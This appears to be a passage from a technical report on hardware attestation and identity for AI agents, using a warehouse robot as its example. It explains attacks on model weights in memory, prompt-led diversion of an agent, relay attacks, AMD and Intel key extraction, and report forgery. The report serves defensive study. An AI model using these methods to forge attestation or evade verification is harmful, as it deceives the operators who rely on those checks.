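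The researchers remotely changed some of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes under a minute and that users would notice nothing. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. The demonstration used NVIDIA's platform, but Eclypsium argues that similar attacks would work on other hardware.

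For agents, subtler changes may matter more. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a warning from Eclypsium's report that an attacker could bias a model towards choosing an unsafe software component or weakening certificate checks. A coding agent with that bias could put the same weakness into many programs. In the warehouse, a small change to R7's planning model might make it request the wrong goods, even though the request would still come from the right agent on the right robot.

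A firmware hash would detect this attack only if the attacker first had to alter something that the server measures at startup. Geller lists many components that can influence a running model, including the operating system, firmware, memory controllers and management processors, and names the host computer as the easiest target. Installing malicious firmware on the host and restarting it should change the register values, but taking over the operating system while it is running does not change them.

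Hashing the model's file before loading it doesn't catch changes made to the model in memory, because the file is unchanged. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's explanation that a sufficiently privileged component can make such changes after the usual checks have finished. The report calls the difference between the model the computer loaded and the one producing the answers an "integrity gap".

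To detect the change directly, the owner would have to hash the weights again while the model is in memory. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at 10 gigabytes a second would take 14 seconds, and an attacker could change the weights after one check and restore them before the next. The checking program must also run outside the attacker's control, because an operating system that the attacker controls can show it a clean copy of the weights.

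Preventing the change is more promising. An NVIDIA spokesperson said in response to the research that strong protections on memory access block this route, and that the industry already knew of such scenarios. In one NVIDIA design for protected AI workloads, an attestation service checks the hardware before releasing the key that decrypts the model. The model then loads directly into the encrypted memory of a trusted execution environment (TEE). An operating system outside the TEE should be unable to read the weights or make a useful change to them.

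This protection depends on the security of the TEE's own firmware, so the model's owner needs to know which version the server is running. A dishonest operator has a reason to install an old one.

### Signing keys that depend on the firmware version

AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the leading TEEs for servers, protects a customer's virtual machine from the company that operates the server. A small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, runs the firmware that manages this protection and signs the attestation reports.

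R7's TPM doesn't run the firmware it reports on, so it can use the same attestation key whatever the robot starts. The Secure Processor, however, runs the same firmware whose version it reports, so an attacker who takes control of an old version could make it report a newer one.

SEV-SNP's predecessors were vulnerable to firmware rollback. Each chip had one fixed signing key, and the firmware version was only a field in the attestation report. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw in it to extract the key, and sign a report with any version in that field. Installing an update afterwards didn't help, because the key stayed the same.

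With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), a signing key that depends on both the chip and its firmware version. Every chip has a secret root seed. Security versions run from 0 to 255, and the chip hashes the root seed once for each step down from 255:

seed for version v = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

The chip's built-in start-up code does the hashing, gives the next stage of firmware only the result for that firmware's version, and blocks further reads of the root seed. The full scheme repeats this for several layers, so the final signing key depends on the versions of the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode.

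A small example uses versions 0 to 5, a root seed of 500 and the earlier toy function with nothing added (31x mod 997).

| Firmware version | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 500 | 545 | 943 | 320 | 947 | 444 |

Firmware version 2 receives 320, from which it can compute 947 and 444, the seeds for the two older versions. AMD allows this so that updated firmware can also attest as an older version. With a real hash function, version 2 could not work backwards to 943, so it cannot make the signature required by a customer who insists on version 3 or later. AMD supplies certificates for each combination of chip and version, so the customer's verifier can tell which key made the signature.

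The scheme depends entirely on the root seed. Anyone who learns that it is 500 can compute the whole table.

### BadFuse: recovering the root seed by software

Shen and Qin recovered the root seed on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, without physical access to the chip. Their attacker controls the server's operating system and can rewrite its firmware, which is the kind of attacker SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from. A dishonest cloud operator could do both, and so could an intruder who has taken over the right administrative systems.

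The first part of the attack, which Shen and Qin named MilanLaunchy, is a rollback. It loads an old bootloader that has a valid AMD signature and exploits a weakness in how Milan decrypts firmware. The signature covers the encrypted code, but nothing verifies the decrypted code. AMD had disclosed the weakness in 2021 without technical details. Shen and Qin used it to run their own code on the Secure Processor while the server started normally.

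AMD cannot remove this weakness from existing chips, because the built-in start-up code is permanent and Milan doesn't refuse old bootloaders. In 2021, AMD instead stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. Shen and Qin judge this an effective response to the first part of their attack. Because the keys are versioned, the hijacked bootloader receives only the seed for the lowest version, like 444 in the example, and cannot sign as newer firmware.

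The second part, BadFuse, bypasses them. Milan stores the root seed in fuses, which each hold one bit and change permanently when the chip blows them. The chip blocks firmware from reading these fuses after startup, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin exploited this in two independent ways. The first makes the chip trust a signing key that the attacker chooses. The chip then accepts malicious firmware labeled version 255, and the seed for that version is the root seed itself. The second recovers the root seed by trying to change it and checking whether the resulting signing key changes.

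With the root seed, an attacker can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. A customer's verifier with an up-to-date list can still accept the report, because the attacker can claim whatever version the list requires. If R7's planning model ran on such a server, the server's operator could send the warehouse a valid report and then read the model or alter its weights.

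The researchers carried out the full attack on Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors. They found that AMD's Zen 1, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors do not have the decryption weakness. Zen 4 and Zen 5 also compare a hash of the decrypted firmware with a signed value. Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors share Milan's vulnerable start-up code. They have no versioned key to steal, but MilanLaunchy could let someone in the supply chain get past Platform Secure Boot and hide code in a computer that appears to start normally. To reduce this risk, AMD recommends protecting the flash chip, for example by rewriting it with an official firmware image.

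Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD acknowledged it, asked them to wait until 12 May, and then published a security notice. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

BadFuse depends on an earlier attack, as AMD says, but owners of Milan processors cannot prevent that attack, so the dependency offers them little reassurance. In its 2021 response, AMD accepted that attackers could run old firmware and relied on the versioned key to expose them, but BadFuse defeats that key.

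Shen and Qin suggest that designers block writes to the fuses that hold the seed, or enforce the error checks that AMD designed for those fuses but left off. Designers could also remove the option to install a custom signing key, or derive the signing key from a measurement of the firmware, as DICE does, so that malicious firmware gets a different key even if it claims a high version number. Deriving the key this way would stop the first method but not the second. It would also prevent AMD from releasing several builds under one version number, and updated firmware could no longer attest as an older version.

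Most of these changes would need new chips. A customer who trusts the cloud operator can still use a Milan processor's reports, for instance to check for mistakes. A customer who wants protection from the operator should not accept the firmware version in those reports as proof, and would do better to require a processor without the MilanLaunchy weakness.

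## Proving the binding on each request, and relaying the proof from another machine

Enrolment records that R7's attestation key (AK) belongs to R7's agent, but the stock system still has to connect each request for goods to that record. In the May version of the registry draft, the registrar issues short-lived tokens that are useless without the AK. This stops a thief who has only copied data from R7, but not a relay attack, in which another machine passes the challenges it receives to R7's chip and presents the answers as its own.

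### Tokens tied to a key

To get a token, R7's agent asks the registrar for a challenge. The registrar sends a nonce, R7's TPM signs it with the AK, and the registrar checks the signature against the public key on record. The registrar then issues a signed token, which in Drake's design contains:

- the agent's name
- the service that may accept the token, here the stock system
- an expiry time, which should normally be no more than five minutes away
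- the SHA-256 hash of the AK's public key

The last entry distinguishes this token from a bearer token. The stock system must verify that the sender can use the matching private key, which is inside R7's TPM. Drake also forbids registrars from giving hardware-backed agents a shared password or a reusable token for obtaining new tokens, because a thief could copy either. Instead, R7 signs a new challenge each time it needs a new token.

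The sample token in the draft contains no firmware measurement, so the stock system still needs a quote to check R7's firmware.

### Mutual TLS and signed requests

R7 has two ways to prove that it holds the key. Drake prefers mutual TLS. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity with a certificate. R7 presents a certificate for the AK, and its TPM signs a hash of the handshake messages. The stock system checks the signature, then compares the key's hash with the hash in the token. One TPM signature covers every request on that connection, which helps when an agent sends requests faster than the TPM can sign them.

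Mutual TLS fails when an intermediary, such as a company's web gateway, ends the agent's connection and opens its own connection to the service. For such cases Drake uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an existing standard in which the client signs each request separately. The draft extends the standard so that the signature covers:

- a unique number, which the service accepts only once
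- the service's latest nonce, if it has issued one
- the type of request and the full web address
- hashes of the token, the message body and the important headers

Someone who records R7's signed request for two boxes from shelf 14 cannot use it again, because the stock system has already accepted its number. They also cannot change two boxes to twenty, because the body's hash would no longer match.

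If the TPM is too slow to sign every request, the agent may use an ordinary software key that the AK has certified for up to an hour. This brings back a secret that a thief can copy. Malware that steals the key and the current token can impersonate R7 from another computer until the token expires. If the malware stays on R7 and keeps sending out fresh tokens, the thief can keep using the key for up to an hour.

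### What a thief can do with a copied token

| What the attacker has | Can the attacker order goods? |
|---|---|
| A copied token | No, the stock system also requires a signature |
| A recorded DPoP request that the stock system has accepted | No, its number has been used |
| A copied token and the software key certified by the AK | Yes, from anywhere, until the token expires |
| Malware on R7 that can use the TPM | Yes, for as long as it has access |
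| A copied token, at a service that checks only the registrar's signature | Yes, from anywhere, until the token expires |

The last row describes a careless service. Drake warns that such a service turns the token back into a bearer token and loses the benefit of the hardware.

In the Nx case, malware posted developers' secrets in public repositories. If the tokens among them had been key-bound, strangers who found them could not have used them. The malware could still have requested signatures from the chip while running on a developer's machine.

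### Proof of residency

A local service can also check that the program making a request is running on the right machine. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive Attestation for Sovereign Workloads*, call this proof of residency. They aim to address stolen credentials in general, as well as the needs of companies whose software must by law stay in a particular country. Their work is an Internet-Draft, whose 25 February 2026 version expired on 29 August.

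Each machine runs an identity service that vouches for the programs on it. With mutual TLS, the exchange would work like this for R7:

1. R7's agent connects to the stock system. Its certificate includes the public key of R7's identity service.
2. The agent asks the stock system for a nonce.
3. The agent writes a statement containing the nonce, the time and a hash of the connection's exporter value. Both ends of a TLS connection can compute this value from their shared secrets, and it differs for every connection.
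4. The agent passes the statement to the identity service over a channel that works only within one machine. The service checks which program is asking, then signs.
5. The stock system checks the signature, the nonce and the time. It also computes the exporter value for its own end of the connection and compares the hashes.

A thief who copies R7's certificate and private key to a laptop can open a connection, but the laptop cannot access R7's identity service. The thief also cannot reuse a statement that R7 made for itself, because that statement contains a different exporter value.

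In another version, for DPoP, the statement contains the hash of the agent's DPoP key instead of the exporter value. This version ties the proof to a key and a time, but not to a connection.

All of this depends on the integrity of the identity service, which Krishnan and colleagues leave to a companion draft. They allow a basic form in which only the operating system protects the service, and a stronger form rooted in hardware. They write that an attacker cannot produce a valid proof without compromising the service. This claim seems too strong, because malware that passes for the approved program could request a signature from the service.

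R7's TPM can make a similar proof that includes the firmware if R7 puts this hash in the quote's field for outside data:

H(nonce || exporter value || agent name)

One signature by the AK then covers the chip, the firmware measurements, the agent's name and the current connection. Krishnan and colleagues describe a similar use of the outside-data field in TEE reports.

### The Agent Authenticator

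Neither method specifies which programs on R7 may request a signature. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, addresses this by treating the AI model and everything it starts as untrusted. A separate background program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware. The model can request an action but never receives a key or a long-lived token.

The design borrows from passkeys, the key pairs that replace passwords on many websites. With a passkey, the browser determines which site the user has reached, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature meant for the real one. In Ganesan's design, the agent's runtime, the software that launches the agent and manages its connections, determines which system the agent has reached. Suppose hostile text leads R7's agent to a fake stock system, which forwards a challenge from the real one. The runtime reports the fake system's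 address, and the authenticator has no key for that address, so the fake system gets no signature.

Services learn how well an agent's keys are protected from one of four assurance levels.

| Level | Where the keys are |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud identity alone |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware such as a TPM, with the host's software not isolated |
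| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with the runtime measured |

R7 could reach AL2. A service can base its rules on these levels, for example by requiring AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes software.

A named person sets the agent's limits in a mandate signed with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the lowest acceptable assurance level, an expiry date and any actions that need fresh approval. R7's mandate might let it fetch boxes from aisles 1 to 10 until Friday, but require a supervisor's approval for whole pallets. The supervisor would see each pallet request on a phone, and the approval would cover only that request. An agent may pass some of its authority to another agent if the mandate allows it, but never more than it has.

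The authenticator also puts a rising counter in every signature. If the stock system receives a counter value no higher than the last one, it treats this as a sign of cloning and revokes the key. When all checks pass, the service issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key through DPoP.

This design has no full implementation. Ganesan reports no measurements and has analysed its security only informally. The conclusion that it would have blocked the Nx theft is a judgement from the incident reports, not a test result. The authenticator's method of recognising the requesting program is a known weak point. It signs only for processes descended from those it launched, but an administrator can defeat this software check. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature.

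### Forwarding the challenge to a genuine machine

That weak point matters because a program on R7 can request signatures on behalf of a machine elsewhere. Suppose the contractor who runs R7 also has a robot called X, whose altered firmware ignores the speed limit. The stock system would refuse X, so the contractor leaves R7 parked in a corner, unaltered and switched on, and links the two:

1. X connects to the stock system under R7's name.
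2. The stock system sends X a nonce and asks for a quote.
3. X forwards the nonce to R7.
4. R7's TPM signs a quote. Its register holds 366, the approved value in the toy example.
5. X returns the quote, and the stock system releases the goods to X.

Every statement in the quote is true. R7's chip signed it, R7 started with approved firmware, and the nonce is fresh because R7 answered a moment ago. But the signature only shows which chip answered, and doesn't show which machine the stock system reached. The nonce doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker obtains a new answer instead of replaying an old one.

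Mutual TLS has the same gap. X can carry out the handshake itself and send R7 only the hash to be signed. R7's TPM signs it, and X keeps the connection's secret keys. Since one signature covers the whole connection, X can then send many requests without contacting R7 again. Drake writes that mutual TLS lets both parties be confident they have reached the genuine hardware-backed machine, but this holds only if R7's software refuses to sign for connections that end elsewhere.

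Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack. In Parno's version, a user checks whether the computer in front of them is safe. Malware on that computer forwards the check to the attacker's own machine, which has a genuine TPM, and returns that machine's good answer. The user doesn't know which TPM is inside the computer, so an answer from any genuine TPM will pass. The contractor's task is harder because the stock system recognizes R7's key, so X can't produce the proof without R7. An outsider would need malware on R7, and would lose access whenever somebody switched R7 off.

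### Diversion and relay in attested TLS

In 2026, researchers published papers on related weaknesses in systems that protect private AI workloads. They had reported one weakness, a relay attack, to a vendor in October 2025. The systems use attested TLS, which combines a TLS connection with attestation evidence. The server usually supplies the evidence, so the client can check that the server runs approved software in a TEE before sending it data. R7 might use attested TLS to send the warehouse's floor plan to a planning model on a rented server.

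One weakness is diversion, in which an attacker on the network redirects R7 to a different server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that attested TLS protocols such as Intel's RA-TLS send attestation evidence in place of the certificate that would normally identify the server. R7 can check what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so the attacker can redirect R7 to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has compromised just one such TEE could use it against all of these connections.

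Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet studied relay, a separate weakness. They started with a protocol model in which diversion was already fixed, then used ProVerif, a program that searches such models for attacks, to check whether a client could still accept evidence from the wrong machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that accompanies the peer-reviewed paper, summarises the results.

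They tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection during the handshake. Four use a single value, and the other three combine the last three values in this table.

| Value in the evidence | How an attacker gets evidence that contains it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Forwards the nonce to a genuine server |
| A separate attestation nonce | Forwards that nonce in the same way |
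| An early exporter value, computed from the client's first message | Forwards the message or the value |
| The server's public key | Uses a stolen copy of the matching private key |

None of the seven prevented relay. The client accepts evidence from a genuine TEE while the attacker's machine holds the keys to the connection.

The attack is harder when the evidence includes the server's public key, because the attacker then also needs the private key that the server uses for TLS. This key is separate from the chip's attestation key, and software normally creates it inside the TEE. It might leak through a software flaw, or an operator might have supplied it from outside, as Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet note in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, describes relay attacks that use extracted TLS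 keys against a system called Cocos AI. It has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

The underlying difficulty is that evidence carried in a handshake message cannot contain a value that depends on the finished keys for application data. TLS derives those keys partly from a hash of the handshake messages, so the keys depend on the evidence. After the handshake, both sides can compute an exporter value that covers the whole exchange, and the server can put that value in its evidence. In March 2026 the three researchers knew of no attacks on this later form of attestation, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exist.

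Several developers have changed their systems. The people behind one affected IETF draft withdrew it in July, and in September Privasys moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered two systems vulnerable: Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's service as Private Processing, which Meta built for WhatsApp.

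Cocos AI still attests during the handshake but now uses an exporter value. Its *Beyond the Identity Crisis* presents this as the end of a significant class of relay attacks, though the developers are also looking into attestation after the handshake for a tighter binding. In August they published two more advisories, both with a score of 9.1. A good binding value gives no protection if the software doesn't check it, and one advisory describes a verifier that could accept evidence from AMD processors even when the binding value field was empty.

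Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. It responds to news coverage suggesting that the whole technology had failed. Anjuna sells software for this market, but the findings support its point, since the researchers' own fix is to move attestation to after the handshake.

### Is the residency draft's endpoint certain?

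Krishnan and colleagues claim that in the TEE form of their method, if the exporter value in the evidence matches the service's own, the service is certainly talking to the "exact same entity" that produced the evidence.

The method avoids the main flaw in the seven that failed. R7 makes its statement after the handshake, and the exporter value depends on secrets that only the two ends of the connection share. Suppose X has one connection to the stock system, with an exporter value of 640, and another to R7, with a value of 215. If R7 attests its own connection, its evidence contains 215. The stock system expects 640, so it rejects that evidence when X relays it.

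However, R7's TPM signs whatever number a program on R7 supplies as the exporter value, rather than computing the value itself. If the contractor installs a program that accepts 640 from X and passes it to the TPM, the evidence contains 640 and the check succeeds. TEEs work similarly. Sardar and colleagues point out that AMD's firmware signs data from a virtual machine without interpreting it.

A match therefore shows that some program with access to R7's attestation function submitted the right number. The match shows that the connection ends at R7 only if that program never submits values from connections other than its own. With a TEE, the verifier can check this by comparing the program's measurement with that of reviewed code. R7 has only a TPM, and its start-up measurements normally leave out the agent's program. The operator of an honest fleet can have Linux's Integrity Measurement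 Architecture (IMA) record the programs that run, so a relay program shows up in the log. Without such a record, the claim of certainty is not justified for a robot like R7.

The results on attested TLS also don't automatically apply to R7, because they come from models in which a server proves itself to a client, whereas R7 is a client that proves itself to a server. If a gateway checks the exporter value for the stock system, as the draft permits, the stock system has to trust the gateway as well.

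### Checking where the connection ends

Some designs try to control which values a machine will attest. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which does this for servers in protected virtual machines. In a TLS handshake the server picks a secret number y and sends the client a public value, Y = gʸ. TLSLatch puts this hash in the evidence:

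b = H(server label, group, Y)

An observer inside the virtual machine watches its connections, and TLSLatch attests a public key-exchange value, Y, only if it belongs to an active connection there. A relaying machine therefore can't get evidence for a Y it chose itself. If it passes on the genuine server's Y, it can't read the traffic because it doesn't know the corresponding secret, y. The method works with existing TLS software, but the verifier has to trust the virtual machine's kernel and TLS library, and y has to stay secret.

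Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, deal with a relay inside a single service. Their prototype uses Intel SGX, a TEE that protects one part of a program, called an enclave, while the rest runs outside. The outside part could be malicious and send the enclave's request for evidence to a healthier machine. To prevent this, the design adds a trusted background program with an enclave of its own:

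1. The verifier sends a nonce to the application's enclave, which passes it through the outside part to the background program.
2. The background program obtains a TPM quote, hashes the outside part's code together with the nonce, and has its own enclave encrypt the nonce.
3. The application's enclave encrypts the same nonce with its own key and compares the results.
4. If they match, it sends the evidence to the verifier.

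The two enclaves derive the same key only if they are on the same machine and are signed by the same developer. If the part outside the enclave has sent the request to another machine, the results differ and the enclave stops.

Sasaki and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, and report that it meets their requirements, including protection against relay. The proof assumes that the kernel and the background program remain uncompromised after startup, that no other program can use the relevant TPM functions, and that nobody physically moves the TPM to another machine. PRA-TLS would therefore help against a malicious application, but not against a contractor who moves the TPM or an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel. R7 would also need a processor with a TEE.

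### Proof of Cloud

A relay can also combine evidence from chips in two different machines. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who runs a protected virtual machine on a server at home, where physical attacks are possible, and wants customers to believe that the server is in a reputable data centre. The attacker presents a valid TEE report from the home server together with a valid TPM quote from a genuine cloud server.

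Their defence links the two in several steps:

- The cloud provider certifies the TPM in each of its servers, which tells the verifier that the TPM is in the provider's data centre.
- When the server starts, it records its hypervisor and the program that provides a virtual TPM in PCRs 17 and 18.
- The virtual TPM's signing key works only while those registers hold the approved values, and the physical TPM signs a statement about that key.
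- The TEE's report includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key.
- The verifier checks that the start-up measurements in the TEE's report agree with those in the TPM quote.

The agreement in the last step does not by itself prove that both reports come from the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that two servers running the same software have the same register values, as R7 and R8 do. They rely on the provider's certificate to identify the machine and on the matching measurements to show that both reports come from it. An attacker can start identical software on a second server, so the protection also seems to depend on the approved host software not letting its virtual TPM serve a virtual machine on another server.

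The team built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and gave a formal proof that covers attackers who control the host's software. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware in the data centre. The team argues that the provider can be trusted because being caught would cost it more in lost business than an attack could earn. In the more common arrangement, where the provider also runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, customers depend on its honesty even more.

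This suits the rented server that runs R7's planning model better than it suits R7. A warehouse robot operates outside a data centre, and the contractor who looks after it might also be the one who attacks it. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could certify machines outside data centres if they have tamper-evident cases and keep records of intrusions.

### Time limits

Forwarding a challenge takes time, so a verifier could reject slow answers. The registry draft includes such a test, though Drake does not use it on each request. When an agent has both a TPM and a smart card, both must sign the same nonce within a recommended 365 milliseconds. The test is meant to show that one operator controls both devices, so that the card can serve as a backup if the TPM fails.

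The 365-millisecond limit is far too long to show that the devices are in the same place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If signing took no time, the limit would allow a round trip to a device 36,500 kilometres away, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. If signing took 200 milliseconds, the remaining 165 would still allow a round trip to a device 16,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower and less direct, but an attacker could still easily forward the nonce to a card in another city.

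A much tighter limit would probably be unreliable, because a relay over 20 kilometres adds only about 0.2 milliseconds and a TPM's signing time is likely to vary by more than that. X and R7 are in the same building, so their relay would add even less. Rezabek and colleagues likewise criticise methods that infer a server's location from network delays, because network noise makes them inaccurate.

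### Lists of known devices

A verifier can also limit which chips may answer. If the stock system accepted any genuine TPM, the contractor could use a cheap computer to answer for X. The stock system has R7's public key on record, so only R7's chip can answer under R7's name, which defeats Parno's original attack.

Lists also work well against diversion. If R7 has a list of the processors its cloud provider uses, an attacker cannot redirect R7 to a compromised server elsewhere. Intel has a system that uses a signed statement to name the organisation that owns a processor, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proves which organisation a machine belongs to. However, getting a reliable list is difficult. Rezabek and colleagues expect it would be hard to persuade cloud companies to publish the necessary information, and participants in the IETF's discussion of attested TLS have asked how a service would obtain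 the right processor identifiers.

However, a statement of who owns a machine doesn't verify the software running on it. A provider could run an altered hypervisor on a server correctly listed as its own, so Rezabek and colleagues recommend combining ownership statements with measurements of the host. They also propose a public register of attestation keys, where a verifier could look for signs that several virtual machines share one key.

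In the warehouse, a list means that only R7 could help X, rather than any computer with a TPM. This stops most outsiders, but the contractor has access to R7 and can still use it to help X unless the stock system can also check that R7's software attests only R7's own connections.

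## Stealing the keys behind the fingerprint

A relay works only while R7 is switched on, but an attacker who copied the private key out of R7's chip would no longer need the robot. Many designs assume that nobody can do this or, like Ganesan's, exclude the attackers who might. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe extracting an Intel attestation key with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They write that projects relying on trusted execution environments (TEEs) often argue that such attacks need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

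### What a copied key is worth

R7's TPM will not sign a made-up quote with its attestation key (AK), but that safeguard does not work once the key is outside the chip. A laptop program with a copy of R7's AK can write the approved register value, 366, into a quote. It can add the stock system's nonce and the exporter value of the laptop's own connection, sign the result, and attach an event log listing 120, 45 and 300. All the stock system's checks then pass, although the laptop has never run R7's firmware.

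How much an attacker gains depends on which secret they have.

| What the attacker has | Does R7 have to be running? | Can the attacker claim any firmware? | Does a new AK stop the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the AK inside R7's TPM | Yes | No | No, if the access continues |
| A copy of the AK | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of the seed inside the TPM | No | Yes | No |

A copied seed is the worst case because the attacker can recompute the endorsement key (EK) from it. They would then have R7's fingerprint and could answer enrolment challenges as R7, so the warehouse would have to replace the chip.

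A stolen TEE key can do wider damage than a stolen AK. An attacker who copies R7's AK can impersonate only R7, since the stock system has that key on record as R7's. Many services that use TEEs accept a report from any genuine, up-to-date processor, so an attacker can use a key stolen from one server to forge reports about software on any computer.

### TEE.fail: reading keys from encrypted memory

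Chuang and colleagues published their attack in October 2025. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and exposes the signals passing between them. Earlier estimates put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser.

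The processor encrypts everything it sends to this memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt a value can still recognise it when it reappears at that address. If the observer also knows which values a program might use, they can compile a dictionary of ciphertexts and look up each one they see.

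This is enough to recover a signing key. To make a signature with the common ECDSA method, a program picks a secret number k and processes it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from a table. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries, then matched them with the entries the program used, which revealed k. The private key d follows from the equation

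s × k = h + r × d

where r and s are the two parts of the signature and h comes from the hash of the message. Suppose r is 7, s is 17 and h is 5. An attacker who learns that k is 4 has 68 = 5 + 7d, so d is 9. Real signatures use remainders after division by a very large number, but the equation is just as easy to solve. Watching Intel's software sign once was enough to get the key.

The results differed between manufacturers.

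| Technology | What the researchers obtained | What it let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys | Sign a report for any software, with no TEE running |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | Signing keys of a program inside a protected virtual machine | Sign as that program |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | A valid attestation from another computer's GPU | Present it as their own and run GPU work unprotected |

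Only the Intel result clones a hardware identity. The Intel machine was fully updated and had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier that checks for patches would have accepted the forged reports. On AMD, the researchers took keys belonging to software in the virtual machine, not the chip's own attestation key, which BadFuse can reproduce on older Milan processors. AMD had added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop someone monitoring the wires that carry it.

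The researchers achieved the NVIDIA result without a key from the GPU, by forging the Intel report for the host computer and combining it with a genuine GPU report from elsewhere. They tested this on two applications, one of them a front end for a large language model. If R7 sent the warehouse's floor plan to such a service, R7 could receive valid evidence for both the processor and the GPU even though neither protected the data.

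The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for these TEEs, but the interposer can monitor only one channel, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the relevant data on that channel. They also flushed the processor's caches to force the data into memory. The server's owner can do all of this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

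Deriving the key from a physically unclonable function would not have helped, because the attack reads traces that the key leaves while software is using it. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption, which is weaker, to support up to a terabyte, and has indicated that a microcode update cannot change this on existing processors.

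### DDRop: a false report with a genuine signature

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that interferes with memory instead of only observing it. It makes the memory module discard a write and hides the resulting error message. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor reads it as current. The researchers priced the parts at $159 per device for ten devices. An attacker can install the device in minutes and do the rest in software.

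DDRop leaves stale memory in place and does not need to extract an attestation key. On Intel TDX, though, stale memory is enough to forge a report:

1. The attacker starts a protected virtual machine that contains a backdoor.
2. Intel's trusted firmware sets up a page table, which records where the virtual machine's memory is, by writing empty entries.
3. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared earlier. These let the virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory.
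4. The attacker overwrites the record of what the virtual machine started with, for example changing 397 to 366.
5. The virtual machine asks for a report. The processor signs 366 with its genuine key.

The attacker misuses the key in place and has to return to this server for each new report. With the key from TEE.fail, they could forge reports anywhere. The difference hardly matters for a single check, because the verifier receives a valid signature on a false measurement either way.

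The researchers also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which let them copy its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. If an agent kept its signing key in that memory, an attacker could copy the key and use it elsewhere. This attack works only in TDX's default memory-protection mode, whereas forging a report also works in the stronger optional mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. DDRop also affects AMD SEV-SNP, but the forged reports are specific to TDX.

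On AMD, an operator may not need an interposer. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's start-up checks pass, but important memory protections are never set up. The hypervisor can then read a customer's virtual machine or forge valid attestation reports.

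### TPMs: stolen state, false keys and guessed PINs

R7's own identity depends on its TPM, which these memory attacks did not target. Only some of the published attacks on TPMs would let a thief impersonate R7.

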